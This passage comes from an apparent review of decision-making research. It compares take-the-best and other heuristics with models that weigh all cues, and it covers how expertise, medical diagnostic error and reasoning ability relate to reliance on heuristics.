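The links work in both directions. An option that gets ahead strengthens the cues that favour it and weakens the cues against it, so the evidence comes to look more one-sided than it did at first. The result is a coherent interpretation of all the facts. Each link constrains the activations, and the theory is named for the way the network satisfies these constraints as far as possible all at once.

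The number of steps predicts how long a person takes, and the final gap between the options predicts how confident they are. Suppose the decay is .05 and the options suppress each other with a strength of .2. While activations are small, the gap grows by 15 per cent at each step, plus whatever the cues contribute. If the cues contribute .01 per step, the gap reaches .1 after seven steps. If they contribute only .002, because the evidence is nearly balanced, it takes 16 steps. Close decisions should therefore be slow and uncertain. If people instead use take-the-best, two choices that the first cue decides should take equally long, regardless of the other cues.

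In Glöckner and Bröder's first experiment, average response times on the 120 pairs correlated .57 with the predictions of one version of the network and .09 with those of take-the-best. For confidence, the correlations were .62 and .19. These averages mostly reflect the majority whose choices fitted the network. But even among the people whose choices fitted take-the-best, response times and confidence often didn't match its predictions. These people may have been weighing all the cues but giving one far more weight than the rest.

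The network explains the murder-suspect experiments less well. In those experiments, people who seemed to use take-the-best took longer for each extra cue they had to recall, which a network that works on all the cues together does not predict. Evidence accumulation predicts this pattern for people with a low threshold. It also predicts that people with a high threshold will take about the same time on every pair, because they check all the cues. So these response times are good evidence of step-by-step search, but they do not show that the two groups used different processes.

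### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) treats the heuristics as the extreme case of a statistical method that uses all the data. The method estimates a weight for each cue from past cases, as regression does, but it also starts from a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely before any data come in. In the paper's first model, the prior is that each cue points in a known direction and that its weight is probably close to zero.

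Suppose estimates from the data alone give two unrelated cues weights of .6 and .2, each with a standard error of .1. The first weight is then three times the second. If the prior allows weights of roughly .1, combining it with the data lowers the ratio to 2.7. If the prior allows only about .01, the ratio falls to 1.2, and at .001 it is 1.02. Both weights shrink almost to nothing, but the choice depends only on their ratio. As the prior tightens further, the ratio approaches 1 and the method becomes tallying, which counts all cues equally.

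Parpart and colleagues need a second model to derive take-the-best. As this model's prior gets stronger, overlap between the cues affects their weights less, until each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. If the decision rule is then to follow the single cue with the largest weighted value, instead of adding the cues up, the result is take-the-best. If the rule is to count the cues on each side, the same strong prior gives tallying. With a very weak prior, both versions choose as regression does. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores overlap between cues, but the heuristic's reliance on one cue comes from the decision rule, so the unification is less complete than the paper's title suggests.

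Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets from the earlier contests between simple rules and regression. In all 20, priors of intermediate strength predicted new cases better than the heuristics did. They conclude that it is rarely, if ever, best to ignore information, and that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of many environments. But they found the best strength by trying a range of priors and seeing which best predicted the new cases. A person would have to choose the strength in advance, and a poor choice could do worse than tallying.

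We also can't tell from these results what people do. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the mind uses the intermediate models or substitutes heuristics because they take less computation. If it uses the intermediate models, take-the-best could match people's choices well only because it resembles those models.

Bogdan (2026) argues in *Free Energy Heuristics* that it can be best to ignore information. The theory describes someone who is unsure how reliable their own evidence is. With each extra cue, they learn something about the world but also become more committed to a view of their own reliability, and the theory penalizes this commitment. If the person thinks extreme levels of reliability are likely enough, the best policy is to stop after a limited number of cues. Under a further condition, this policy always makes the same choice as take-the-best. The theory conflicts with Parpart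 and colleagues because of the added penalty. If accuracy is all that matters, a person who combines the evidence correctly can't expect to do worse by using one more cue.

### Rules that a learner discovers

Parpart and colleagues chose the priors and decision rules themselves. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (2020), Binz, Gershman and colleagues used a computer model that learned its decision strategy through training. They trained it on many small problems in which it had to learn which of two options scores higher, and they limited how much computation it could use. This is called meta-learning because the model learns how to learn from a few examples of a new problem.

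What the model learned depended on the information it was given beforehand. When it was given the ranking of the cues by importance, but not whether a high value was good or bad, it came to rely on a single cue. When it was given the direction of each cue but not the ranking, it weighted them equally. When it was given neither, it used a weighted combination. The first two rules suit a learner with few examples and little computing power. If the directions are unknown, the learner needs to work out only the direction of the best cue. If they are known, it can weight the cues equally without learning anything more. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls these rules resource-rational, meaning that they make the best use of limited computation.

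Binz and colleagues found the same pattern in three experiments with people. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed so much about how common heuristics are, since the studies gave people different information about the cues. It also means that a person could seem to switch between take-the-best, tallying and weighing while using one learning process throughout.

In the work above, the researchers generated the training problems from a formula they wrote. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, instead had a language model write about 7,000 problems for each of the three conditions, because they wanted problems with the statistics of everyday life. They trained a neural network on these problems with no explicit limit on computation. The network still concentrated its weights most when it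 knew the ranking and spread them most evenly when it knew the directions.

They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all the weights are equal. If one cue had all the weight, it would be .50 with two cues and .75 with four. The coefficient averaged .34 when the ranking was known, .07 when the directions were known and .18 when neither was known. With a known ranking, the network therefore gave one cue more weight but did not ignore the others, although Jagadish and colleagues describe it as using a one-reason strategy.

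The researchers also compared this network with other models of how people choose, including a single-cue rule and an equal-weight rule. The network best described an estimated 73 per cent of people when the options had two attributes and 63 per cent when they had four. But the people in these two experiments knew neither the ranking nor the directions of the cues, and the theory itself predicts that people weigh cues in that condition. The result is good evidence that people weigh cues when they have to learn everything from feedback, but it doesn't show how many would do so if they knew which cue was best.

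### The objection that one process can imitate anything

Defenders of the toolbox reply that a model flexible enough to reproduce every strategy explains little. A model with an adjustable threshold can fit both someone who stops after one cue and someone who checks six, by setting the threshold low or high. The network can reproduce take-the-best if one cue is strong enough, and a Bayesian model can reproduce tallying if the prior is strong enough. Take-the-best has no adjustable parameters, so every choice against the best cue is evidence against it. A threshold model also needs an account of how people set the threshold, which is the strategy selection problem in another form.

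The toolbox is also flexible. In the choice between cities A and B, take-the-best picks A and tallying picks B, so a toolbox containing both can explain either answer. Each side needs to make predictions in advance. A supporter of thresholds could estimate a person's threshold from one set of problems and use it to predict when that person will stop searching in another. A supporter of the toolbox could say which features of a problem will make people use which rule.

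A theory that makes clear predictions can still be hard to distinguish from its rivals. In research on how people judge noisy images, *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* reports that many results taken as signs of adding up evidence are also predicted by strategies that don't add it up. For example, people usually become more accurate the longer they watch. They could be adding up evidence, or they could be waiting for one clear glimpse and have more chances to get it.

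One test compares a single process directly with a mixture of two. In Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, software proposed theories and tested them on 250 people, who chose between products that several experts had rated 0 or 1. The participants knew how reliable each expert was. One theory weights each expert by their validity raised to a power:

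weight = validity<sup>*k*</sup>

With *k* = 0, all the weights are equal and the theory becomes tallying. With *k* = 1, the weights equal the validities, which these researchers call weighted adding. When *k* is large, the theory predicts the same choices as take-the-best. In the rival theory, people use take-the-best on some choices and weighted adding on others, again with adjustable weights.

Across ten experiments, the single formula's typical error in predicting the share of people who would choose each product was about 10 percentage points, compared with 22 for the mixture. The formula also did best on data from an earlier study by other researchers, with an error of 19 points, compared with 23 for weighted adding and 28 each for take-the-best and tallying.

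This comparison avoids part of the flexibility objection, because the software drew *k* for each simulated person from a range it had set, instead of adjusting *k* to fit each real person. But the mixture may have lost because its ranges were badly chosen. And since the test used the share of people choosing each option, it provides little evidence about whether any one person was switching between rules.

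The formula also shows that a person who weighs every cue correctly may need to exaggerate the differences between cues only slightly to make the same choices as someone using take-the-best. With validities of .9, .8, .7 and .6, as in the earlier study, setting *k* to 4 gives nearly the same relative weights as the log odds, which are the right weights if the cues are independent. Setting *k* to 5 gives weights of .59, .33, .17 and .08. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so the choices are always the same as with take-the-best, and choices alone can't show which process the person used.

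Jagadish and colleagues also ran experiments in which the experts gave graded ratings, such as 0 to 5. Take-the-best and tallying consider only which product has the higher rating, so under either rule the level of the ratings should not matter. But people gave more weight to a one-point advantage between low ratings than between high ones. In a follow-up, 58 per cent of choices favoured a product ahead by 1 to 0 on one rating over a product ahead by 5 to 4 on another. Ordinary weighted adding does not predict this either. On pairs designed to separate the theories, people's choices matched a version of weighted adding with diminishing returns more often than they matched ordinary weighted adding (by 26 percentage points), take-the-best (27) or tallying (36).

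A two-stage theory does almost as well as the single weighing process that these results seem to favour. In the version described by Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, people check cues in order of validity and may stop when one option has a large enough relative advantage on a cue. If no cue stops the search, they add up all the cues, weighted by validity. On the ten experiments with graded ratings, this theory's typical error was about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for take-the-best and 40 for tallying. Weighted adding with diminishing returns had an error of 13 points, but the software had developed that theory from these same ten experiments, whereas the two-stage theory came from simulated choices. The data therefore count heavily against take-the-best and tallying as complete accounts of what people do, but we can't tell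 from them whether people always weigh everything or do so only when no single cue is decisive.

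## Do people who know more about a subject rely on heuristics less?

If people use rules of thumb because they lack facts, they should use them less as they learn more. Someone who has memorised the populations of Germany's cities doesn't need to compare their football teams. On this simple hypothesis, heuristics fill the gaps in a person's domain knowledge, meaning their facts about a subject and their experience of it, and fade as the gaps close. (Learned rules of reasoning, which the psychologist Keith Stanovich calls mindware, are a different kind of knowledge.)

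The recognition heuristic is an exception because people can use it only when they have heard of exactly one of two options. Learning more names gives them more chances to use it until they have heard of half the options, and fewer after that. Among 100 cities, a person who has heard of 10 can use it on 900 pairs, a person who has heard of 50 on 2,500, and a person who has heard of 90 on 900.

Take-the-best also requires some knowledge. To compare two cities using only the best cue, a person must know several cues and have some idea which is the best guide. Beginners often don't know which cue is best, so experts might use the rule more than beginners do.

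### Burglars, customs officers and lenders

In 2009, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami asked experienced burglars, police officers and graduate students which of two homes was more likely to be burgled, based on eight cues such as location. Take-the-best predicted the choices of the burglars and police officers best, while weighted adding was the best predictor for the students. In 2013, Thorsten Pachur and Gianmarco Marinello found the same difference between airport customs officers and novices who judged which passengers were likely to be smuggling drugs. Most officers' choices fitted take-the-best, while most novices' choices fitted a procedure that weighs many cues.

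These results contradict the simple hypothesis if the experts really ignored the other cues. But the customs officers also saw larger differences between good and bad cues than the novices did, which partly accounted for the difference in strategy. A person who weighs every cue but trusts the best ones far more than the rest can seem to use take-the-best. Experience may therefore have changed how much the officers trusted each cue rather than how many cues they considered.

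The burglars and the police officers also disagreed about which cues were important. Two people can follow take-the-best and still choose different homes, so a person whose choices fit the rule may have put the wrong cue first.

Experts' choices do not always fit a one-cue rule, either. In *Loan officers’ decision strategies*, a preliminary conference paper, Boksem, Fattobene and colleagues (2020) had 42 loan officers at a large Dutch bank choose 30 times which of two companies was more creditworthy. Weighted adding best fitted the choices of 62 per cent of the officers, a version with equal weights 21 per cent, and take-the-best 14 per cent. Eye tracking showed that the officers mostly went through the information in the order it appeared on the screen, whereas someone using take-the-best would start with the most important cue.

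Boksem and colleagues give reasons to expect either result. Practice makes weighing cues easier, which should encourage experts to do it. But lenders see few outcomes, and conditions change, so simple rules may work better for them. The study had no novices, so we can't tell from it whether the officers weighed cues more or less than they did before they gained experience. It does show that not all experts rely on a single cue.

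### What causes a wrong diagnosis?

Medicine has the longest-running dispute about knowledge and heuristics. The dispute is over whether doctors make mistakes mainly because they take shortcuts despite knowing the medicine or because they don't know enough. More knowledge will protect them much less if shortcuts are the main cause.

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, studied 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. They read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. They found faulty thinking in 74 cases and problems with the hospital system, such as poor communication, in 65. Seven cases had neither, so 46 must have had both. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon, and the most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable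 alternatives.

*To Err is Human*, by Mithoowani, Toma and colleagues, gives an example of premature closure. A 55-year-old man who took the painkiller naproxen came to an emergency department with chest pain. A blood test showed a slight sign of heart damage, and the doctors treated him for a heart attack. But he also had a tender upper abdomen and a high white-cell count, which nobody explained. Several hours later he collapsed with a perforated stomach ulcer.

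Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, also blame faulty thinking for most errors. They cite an analysis of more than 23,000 malpractice cases in Massachusetts, a fifth of which involved a diagnostic error. Reasoning lapsed in 73 per cent of these diagnostic cases, while a lack of knowledge was to blame in only 3 per cent of all cases. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the percentages have different bases. Of every 1,000 cases, about 200 involved a diagnostic error, including 146 with a lapse in reasoning, and 30 involved a lack of knowledge. If all 30 were diagnostic cases, a lack of knowledge contributed to 15 per cent of diagnostic errors.

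The main opponent of this view is Geoffrey Norman, a Canadian researcher in medical education. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that errors come from "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge", not from faulty processing.

Part of this disagreement is about words. The doctors who missed the ulcer had certainly heard of ulcers, and would probably have recognised a textbook description of a perforated one. Royce and colleagues count a failure to consider a familiar disease as a lapse in reasoning, while Norman and colleagues count it as a failure to retrieve knowledge the doctors had. But if every failure to think of something counts as a lack of access to knowledge, it is hard to imagine a wrong diagnosis that would count against Norman and colleagues' theory.

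### Counting the same faults in correct diagnoses

Norman (2014), in *The Bias in researching cognitive bias*, has a stronger objection, which he shares with the physician Kevin McLaughlin. They argue that studies that start from errors cannot show what caused them, because nobody has counted how often doctors take the same shortcuts and get the diagnosis right. Norman adds that when the diagnosis is right, we would call the shortcuts heuristics instead of biases. He also thinks some explanations reverse cause and effect. A doctor may skip the right test because they have the wrong disease in mind, which may happen for many reasons besides a bias.

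Reviewers who know that a case ended badly also find more to criticise in it. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight case descriptions and a list of biases to look for. The ending implied that the diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present, scoring between 0 and .044 for each bias on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

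This result casts doubt on how reliably anyone can name the bias behind an error. It is weaker evidence that reviewers are wrong to see faulty thinking at all, because a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad process. Reviewers are therefore partly justified in finding more faults after a bad outcome, though probably not twice as many.

An earlier study did include correct diagnoses. Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012), in *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*, had four experienced internists review the records of 247 patients with breathlessness in five Dutch hospitals. The internists looked for faults at every step, from the questions the doctor asked to the treatment. Adding up the cases gives this table:

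| | Faults in reasoning | No faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, late or missed diagnosis | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| No diagnostic error | 135 | 78 | 213 |
| Total | 163 | 84 | 247 |

The internists found faulty reasoning in 82 per cent of the 34 errors, but also in 63 per cent of the other cases, so its presence in most of the errors does not show that it caused them. Faults still seem to matter, since the diagnosis was wrong in 17 per cent of the cases with faults and 7 per cent of those without. But this difference may be partly hindsight, because the internists could see how each case had turned out.

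The researchers then asked the treating doctors to explain the faults. They classified 58 per cent as "mistakes", meaning that the doctor acted deliberately without knowing that the action was wrong. This category includes more than gaps in knowledge. One doctor, who had just started work, did not know that giving antibiotics first would spoil a sputum test. Another left out a blood test for clots because they "already had a diagnosis", which looks like premature closure. Norman cites the 58 per cent as evidence that most errors come from inadequate knowledge, but it doesn't measure how many do.

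### Why experts can trust fast answers

Many writers on medical error link heuristics to fast, intuitive thinking, often called System 1, and hope that slow, analytical thinking, or System 2, will correct the mistakes. Norman points out that doctors rely more on intuition as they gain experience, so if intuition were the main source of error, experts should do worse than beginners. He argues that experts avoid this because their intuition has better knowledge to draw on.

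Some fast answers may not involve a heuristic. ICE Blog's *Diagnostic Reasoning* suggests that fast thinking may give specialists "rapid access to past experience" instead of a shortcut. A dermatologist who has seen a rash a thousand times can name it at once, perhaps without ignoring any relevant information. If so, researchers who count every quick answer as a heuristic will overestimate how often experts use them.

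Norman also doubts that puzzles for students tell us much about doctors. He adapts the Linda problem to a patient called Rahim, who has weak breath sounds on the left, a tender abdomen and low blood pressure after a car crash, and asks whether he most likely has air trapped around a lung, a ruptured spleen, or both. As with Linda, "both" cannot be the most probable answer. But Norman's colleagues estimate that the risk of death is 16 per cent if doctors treat both conditions and 27 per cent if they treat only the lung. A doctor who answers "both" may be thinking about what to treat, which is a different question but a sensible one in an emergency. Rahim's case also requires medical knowledge, so a student can get it wrong by not knowing what the signs mean.

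Experience does not protect doctors from every error. Royce and colleagues describe an experiment with four cases in which contradictory information appeared halfway through. Senior physicians were no more accurate than medical students and were more likely to stick to their first impression. Mithoowani and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents diagnosed new cases that resembled ones they had just seen but had different causes. The second-year residents were more likely to give the earlier diagnosis, perhaps because the resemblance brought more past experience to mind.

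In another study from the same review, 13 per cent of 75 psychiatrists looked for further information in a way that favoured their preliminary diagnosis, compared with 25 per cent of 75 medical students. So knowing more can make a doctor more prone to one kind of error but less prone to another.

### Teaching about biases and teaching about diseases

By 2017, only three trials had tested whether teaching medical students or residents to recognise specific biases improved their diagnoses. None found a benefit, although such training should help if biases cause most errors. In another trial, some participants used a checklist with questions such as whether they had considered the flaws of heuristic thinking, and others used a list of 25 diseases that might explain the case. Only the list of diseases clearly improved accuracy.

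Telling doctors to slow down also does little, according to Mithoowani and colleagues. A procedure developed by Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their colleagues does seem to help. The doctor returns to the case, writes down which findings fit the first diagnosis and which do not, lists the alternatives, and checks each against the findings in the same way. In one experiment, the procedure helped residents with complex cases but not simple ones, and medical students with simple cases but not complex ones. We would expect this if the procedure works by bringing relevant knowledge to mind, because residents don't need help with simple cases and students know too little about complex ones for reflection to help.

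Royce and colleagues object that some experiments used cases where there was no bias to correct. One case was a textbook description of carbon monoxide poisoning, which a senior resident would recognise before reaching the end. They think researchers should test unusual cases, where a first impression is more likely to mislead. This is a fair criticism of experiments that found no benefit from slowing down, but it doesn't explain why a list of diseases helped when a list of warnings about biases did not.

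Both sides can cite the success of structured reflection as support. Royce and colleagues recommend it as a way for doctors to examine their own thinking, and Norman's side sees it as a way to reorganise what doctors know. The trials count most clearly against the narrower idea that doctors will make fewer errors once they have learned the names of the biases.

### Anchors and repeated falsehoods

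Outside medicine, the simple hypothesis has some support from research on anchoring, the pull of a starting number on an estimate. The psychologists Andrew Smith, Paul Windschitl and Kathryn Bruchmann reported in 2013 that anchors had less influence on people who knew more about the subject. But knowledge does not always remove the effect. In a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents and students toured a house and estimated its value. The asking price, which the researchers varied, influenced both groups. However, an asking price is usually some evidence of a house's value, so an agent who takes it into account is not necessarily making a mistake.

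A weaker effect also doesn't prove that fewer people are anchoring. When people are asked what percentage of United Nations members are African after a wheel of fortune stops at 10 or 65, they may start from that number and move until they reach an answer that seems possible. Someone who thinks anything from 20 to 45 per cent is possible would then say 20 after seeing the 10 and 45 after seeing the 65, a difference of 25 points. Someone who can narrow the range to between 25 and 32 per cent would show a difference of only 7 points while using the same method. Only a person who knows that 54 of the 193 members are African can calculate the answer, 28 per cent, instead of adjusting from the number on the wheel.

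People can also fail to use what they know. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that repeating a false statement makes it seem truer even to people who know better. For example, people who knew that the Scots' pleated skirt is a kilt gave higher truth ratings to the claim that it is a sari if they had read the claim before. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. The effect was a change in average ratings, which doesn't mean that most people came to believe the claim.

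Fazio and colleagues suggest that people often go by familiarity without checking what they know. In 2020, Nadia Brashier and colleagues found that asking people to judge whether statements were true when they first read them prevented the illusory truth effect, if they had the relevant knowledge. Knowledge thus protects people when something prompts them to use it, much as structured reflection helps doctors who already know enough to solve the case.

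### When an explanation makes answers worse

New information can also interfere with what people already know. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 Americans what a new college student should do to avoid gaining weight. The options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends and watching less television. Without added information, 89 per cent chose the diet, which the researchers counted as correct. The figure was 80 per cent after seeing a diagram of the causes of weight gain, and 83 per cent after reading the same information as text.

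A similar diagram had the opposite effect on a less familiar subject. On a question about managing type 2 diabetes, it raised the share of correct answers from 70 to 87 per cent among people who did not have the disease. Among the 23 people who had it, the share fell from eight out of 13 (62 per cent) to five out of ten (50 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A repeat with new participants, which also measured confidence, found the same effects on the weight question and among people without diabetes. The diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident about weight from 83 to 70 per cent. Among people without diabetes, it raised the share who were very confident about diabetes from 42 to 69 per cent. Zheng and colleagues propose that people with experience struggle to combine a new picture of the causes with the one they already have.

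Their last experiment supports this explanation less. Causal information lowered the share of correct answers to a question about retirement savings from 70 to 58 per cent, but the drop was not clearly larger among people who had managed a retirement plan than among those who had not. The weight and diabetes questions also differ in more than familiarity. Each had its own diagram and set of answers, and the diabetes diagram may have been more useful.

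Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people four questions about health and money and had them explain their answers. People were right 62 per cent of the time without causal information, 54 per cent when it was given as text and 50 per cent when it was given as a diagram. Among those given text, people who said that it partly matched their beliefs tended to do worse, while those who said that it did not match at all tended to do better. People may find it harder to combine the text with beliefs that overlap with it than to choose one or the other.

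Some of the "wrong" answers may reflect a different understanding of the question. One participant avoided the diet option because keeping to a healthy diet every day is harder than exercising a few times a week. A diagram that shows several causes of weight gain may encourage people to think about which one a student could change. Their advice would then differ from the researchers' answer without being unreasonable.

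These experiments show that giving people more facts at the moment of choice is not the same as giving them more knowledge, because people still have to work out how the facts fit with what they believe. The experiments did not identify which rules people used. Someone who chose the diet immediately may have used a heuristic or remembered standard advice.

### Fewer errors with the same number of heuristics

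Knowledge affects whether a person needs a rule of thumb, which rule they use, and how good its cues are. Some of these effects can increase reliance on heuristics while others reduce it. The table describes two imaginary doctors who each see 100 patients. Each doctor can identify some patients' conditions with certainty. For the rest, the doctor either relies on the single best sign or weighs all the signs.

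| | Junior doctor | Senior doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 20 patients | 50 patients |
| Relies on one sign | 40 patients, 60% right | 40 patients, 85% right |
| Weighs all the signs | 40 patients, 70% right | 10 patients, 80% right |
| Wrong diagnoses | 28 | 8 |

Over all 100 patients, the senior doctor uses the one-sign heuristic as often as the junior doctor but makes less than a third as many errors. A hospital that reviewed only wrong diagnoses might conclude that experienced doctors use heuristics less. A psychologist who gave both doctors only cases they had to judge would conclude the opposite, because the senior doctor relies on one sign in 80 per cent of such cases and the junior doctor in 50 per cent.

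## Do better reasoners rely on heuristics less?

A senior doctor makes fewer mistakes partly because she knows more medicine. But people also differ in how well they reason, even on puzzles that state all the necessary facts. If heuristics are shortcuts around careful thinking, we might expect better reasoners to use them less.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, and many stop there. But if the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1, so

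*b* + (*b* + 1) = 1.10

2*b* = 0.10

*b* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. People who say 10 cents seem to subtract $1 from $1.10, as though the bat cost $1. They ignore the words "more than the ball", so their method counts as a heuristic.

Shane Frederick included this problem in his Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005 and found that many students at Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got it wrong. The usual explanation is dual-process theory. In its standard form, the fast System 1 produces an answer without effort, and the slower System 2, which takes up working memory, may then check and correct it. People like to save effort, so they often keep the first answer.

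On this account, people who say 5 cents have usually thought of 10 cents and rejected it. Frederick wrote that this was apparent from what people told him and from their scribbles in the margin. Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?* that he did not say how often this happened.

### Which errors go with lower test scores

If good reasoning depends on correcting a first answer, people with more mental capacity should make fewer errors. Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested this in two studies, which they summarised in 2000, by comparing American students' answers to classic reasoning problems with their scores on the SAT, a university admissions test. The first study had about 180 students and the second about 530. The table gives two correlations for problems used in both studies, and a positive number means that students with higher SAT scores did better.

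| What the students had to do | Correlation with SAT score |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a conclusion follows logically, when logic and belief disagree | .47 and .41 |
| Choose which cards to turn over to test a rule | .39 |
| Trust a large survey over one person's vivid story | .35 and .38 |
| Judge an argument without being swayed by their own opinion | .36 and .37 |
| Judge from a table of cases whether two things go together | .24 |
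| Test a hypothesis by changing one thing at a time | .22 |
| Ignore how easily someone could imagine a better outcome | .21 |
| Judge a decision without regard to how it turned out | .17 |
| All seven problems in the second study together | .55 |

Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. SAT scores therefore account for 22 per cent of the variation between students on the first problem in the first study, but only 3 per cent on the last single problem.

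In another study, Stanovich and West gave 150 students the Linda problem. The 121 who rated "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" scored on average 82 points lower on the SAT than the other 29. This is a large difference, but 56 per cent of the students in the top quarter for ability still made the error.

Some errors were almost unrelated to ability. Students with high scores were about as overconfident in their knowledge as other students, and just as likely to overestimate how many people shared their opinions. In 2008, Stanovich and West reported seven more studies in which ability was unrelated to many biases, including anchoring, sunk costs (continuing with something because of the money or time already spent on it) and even the Linda error.

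The results for Linda differ because the researchers asked the question in different ways. In the earlier study, each student saw both statements. In the later one, some students judged "bank teller" and others judged "feminist bank teller". Only students who saw both statements had a chance to notice that one includes the other, which would remind them that a rule of probability applies. High scores thus seem to be linked to using a rule when the problem draws attention to it, and much less to thinking of the rule unprompted.

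### Does ability show which answer is right?

Critics such as Gigerenzer had argued that the experimenters were using the wrong standard in many of these problems. Stanovich and West answered with an idea that Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had proposed in 1974, that people who understand a sound principle better should be more willing to accept it. Students with high SAT scores presumably understand the problems better, and they gave the standard answer to the Linda problem more often. This result is odd if choosing "feminist bank teller" reflects a sensible reading of the question, as the critics said, because it would mean that students with lower scores were more likely to read the question sensibly.

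Stanovich and West applied the same test to problems where it went against the standard answer. On a version of the disease test, students who answered over 90 per cent had higher SAT scores than those who answered under 10 per cent, although the Bayesian answer is about 2 per cent. Something similar happened with a problem about a hit-and-run accident. In the city, 85 per cent of the cabs are green and 15 per cent blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab was blue. Bayes' rule gives

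(.15 × .80) ÷ (.15 × .80 + .85 × .20) = .12 ÷ .29 ≈ .41.

Students who trusted the witness and answered over 70 per cent had higher scores than those who answered close to 41 per cent, the Bayesian answer. Stanovich and West took these results as a reason to doubt whether the Bayesian standard suits such problems.

The disease test is a better reason to doubt their method. In their version, the person was picked at random, so 2 per cent is correct whatever the pattern of SAT scores. The pattern also partly reversed when the researchers removed the phrase "false positive rate", so the wording had probably misled some of the more able students.

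The psychologist Jonathan Baron objected that standards come from analysing a problem, not from asking who agrees with them. Two drops of water added to two more may merge into fewer than four, but nobody concludes that arithmetic is wrong. Likewise, the conjunction rule would still hold even if everyone broke it. The psychologist Peter Ayton compared the argument to an election in which votes count in proportion to IQ. He also suggested that people with more education may be more inclined to read an ambiguous question as mathematical. Ability would then correlate with the standard answer even if both readings were reasonable.

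One of Stanovich and West's own findings fits Ayton's suggestion. Ability made much less difference to how people did on the frequency version of the Linda problem, which leaves less room for interpretation. But we would also expect this if that version makes the right answer easier for everyone to see.

### Three ways to reach the same wrong answer

Suppose a study included 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers. One of them, picked at random, is strong. Is this person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? Even if all the boxers are strong and only one engineer in ten is, there are about 100 strong engineers and 5 strong boxers, so the chance that the person is an engineer is about 95 per cent.

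Fay, Greg and Hana all answer "boxer". Fay has never learned that the size of the groups matters. Greg has, and would say so if asked, but he thinks of a strong boxer so readily that he doesn't notice that the group sizes favor a different answer. Hana does notice, and feels uneasy about her answer, but she either can't stop picturing a boxer or doesn't make the effort to work out which consideration is stronger.

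Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, credits this three-way division to a 2013 article by Wim De Neys and Jean-François Bonnefon. Fay lacks the necessary mindware, meaning she hasn't learned the rule the problem requires. Greg doesn't notice that the rule conflicts with his first answer, and Hana notices the conflict but fails to override her first answer. Stanovich later placed the three failures on a scale of how well a person has learned the rule. Someone who hasn't learned it cannot detect a conflict, because no rule competes with the first answer. The better a person has learned it, the easier it is to detect the conflict and override that answer.

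Intelligent people can lack the mindware a problem requires. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a summary of a book by Stanovich, gives the example of a paediatrician who testified that the odds against two cot deaths in one family were 73 million to 1. He had multiplied the probability of one death by itself, which is correct only if the deaths are independent, but siblings share genes and a home. His medical training had apparently not taught him the rule of probability he needed.

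Only Greg and Hana took a shortcut instead of a method they could have used. On a broad definition, Fay used a heuristic too, since she ignored numbers in front of her. But she did not know they were relevant, and thinking longer would probably not have helped. If we count every wrong answer as a shortcut, we include people like Fay and overstate how often people take shortcuts.

An experiment in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* gives an idea of how large that number might be. People took an eight-item version of Frederick's test and averaged 2.7 correct answers. The researchers then told them which answers were wrong and let them try again, and the average rose to 3.9. On average, people had made 5.3 errors and corrected 1.2 of them, or about 23 per cent. If the other errors all came from not knowing the mathematics, counting every error as an avoidable shortcut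 would overstate the number of shortcuts more than fourfold. The true overestimate is probably smaller, because some people who could have solved the problems may not have tried very hard the second time. On the other hand, some of the corrections may have been lucky guesses.

Greg and Hana are harder to tell apart. Researchers usually look for signs of doubt, such as lower confidence or slower answers. Jérémie Beucler and De Neys describe an example in the Behavioural Public Policy Blog's *When fast is right and slow is wrong* (2026). When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although they know that Noah built the Ark. These people were less confident in their answer than when they answered ordinary questions correctly, even when they had little time and another task to do. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong, but this result is an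 average, so some of them may have noticed nothing.

### Right at the first attempt

In the standard theory, the tempting answer comes first and the correction second. Older experiments could not test this order. They showed that right answers take longer than wrong ones, and that people make more errors when they have only two seconds. Both results fit the theory, but they would also occur if people worked carefully from the start and never considered the tempting answer.

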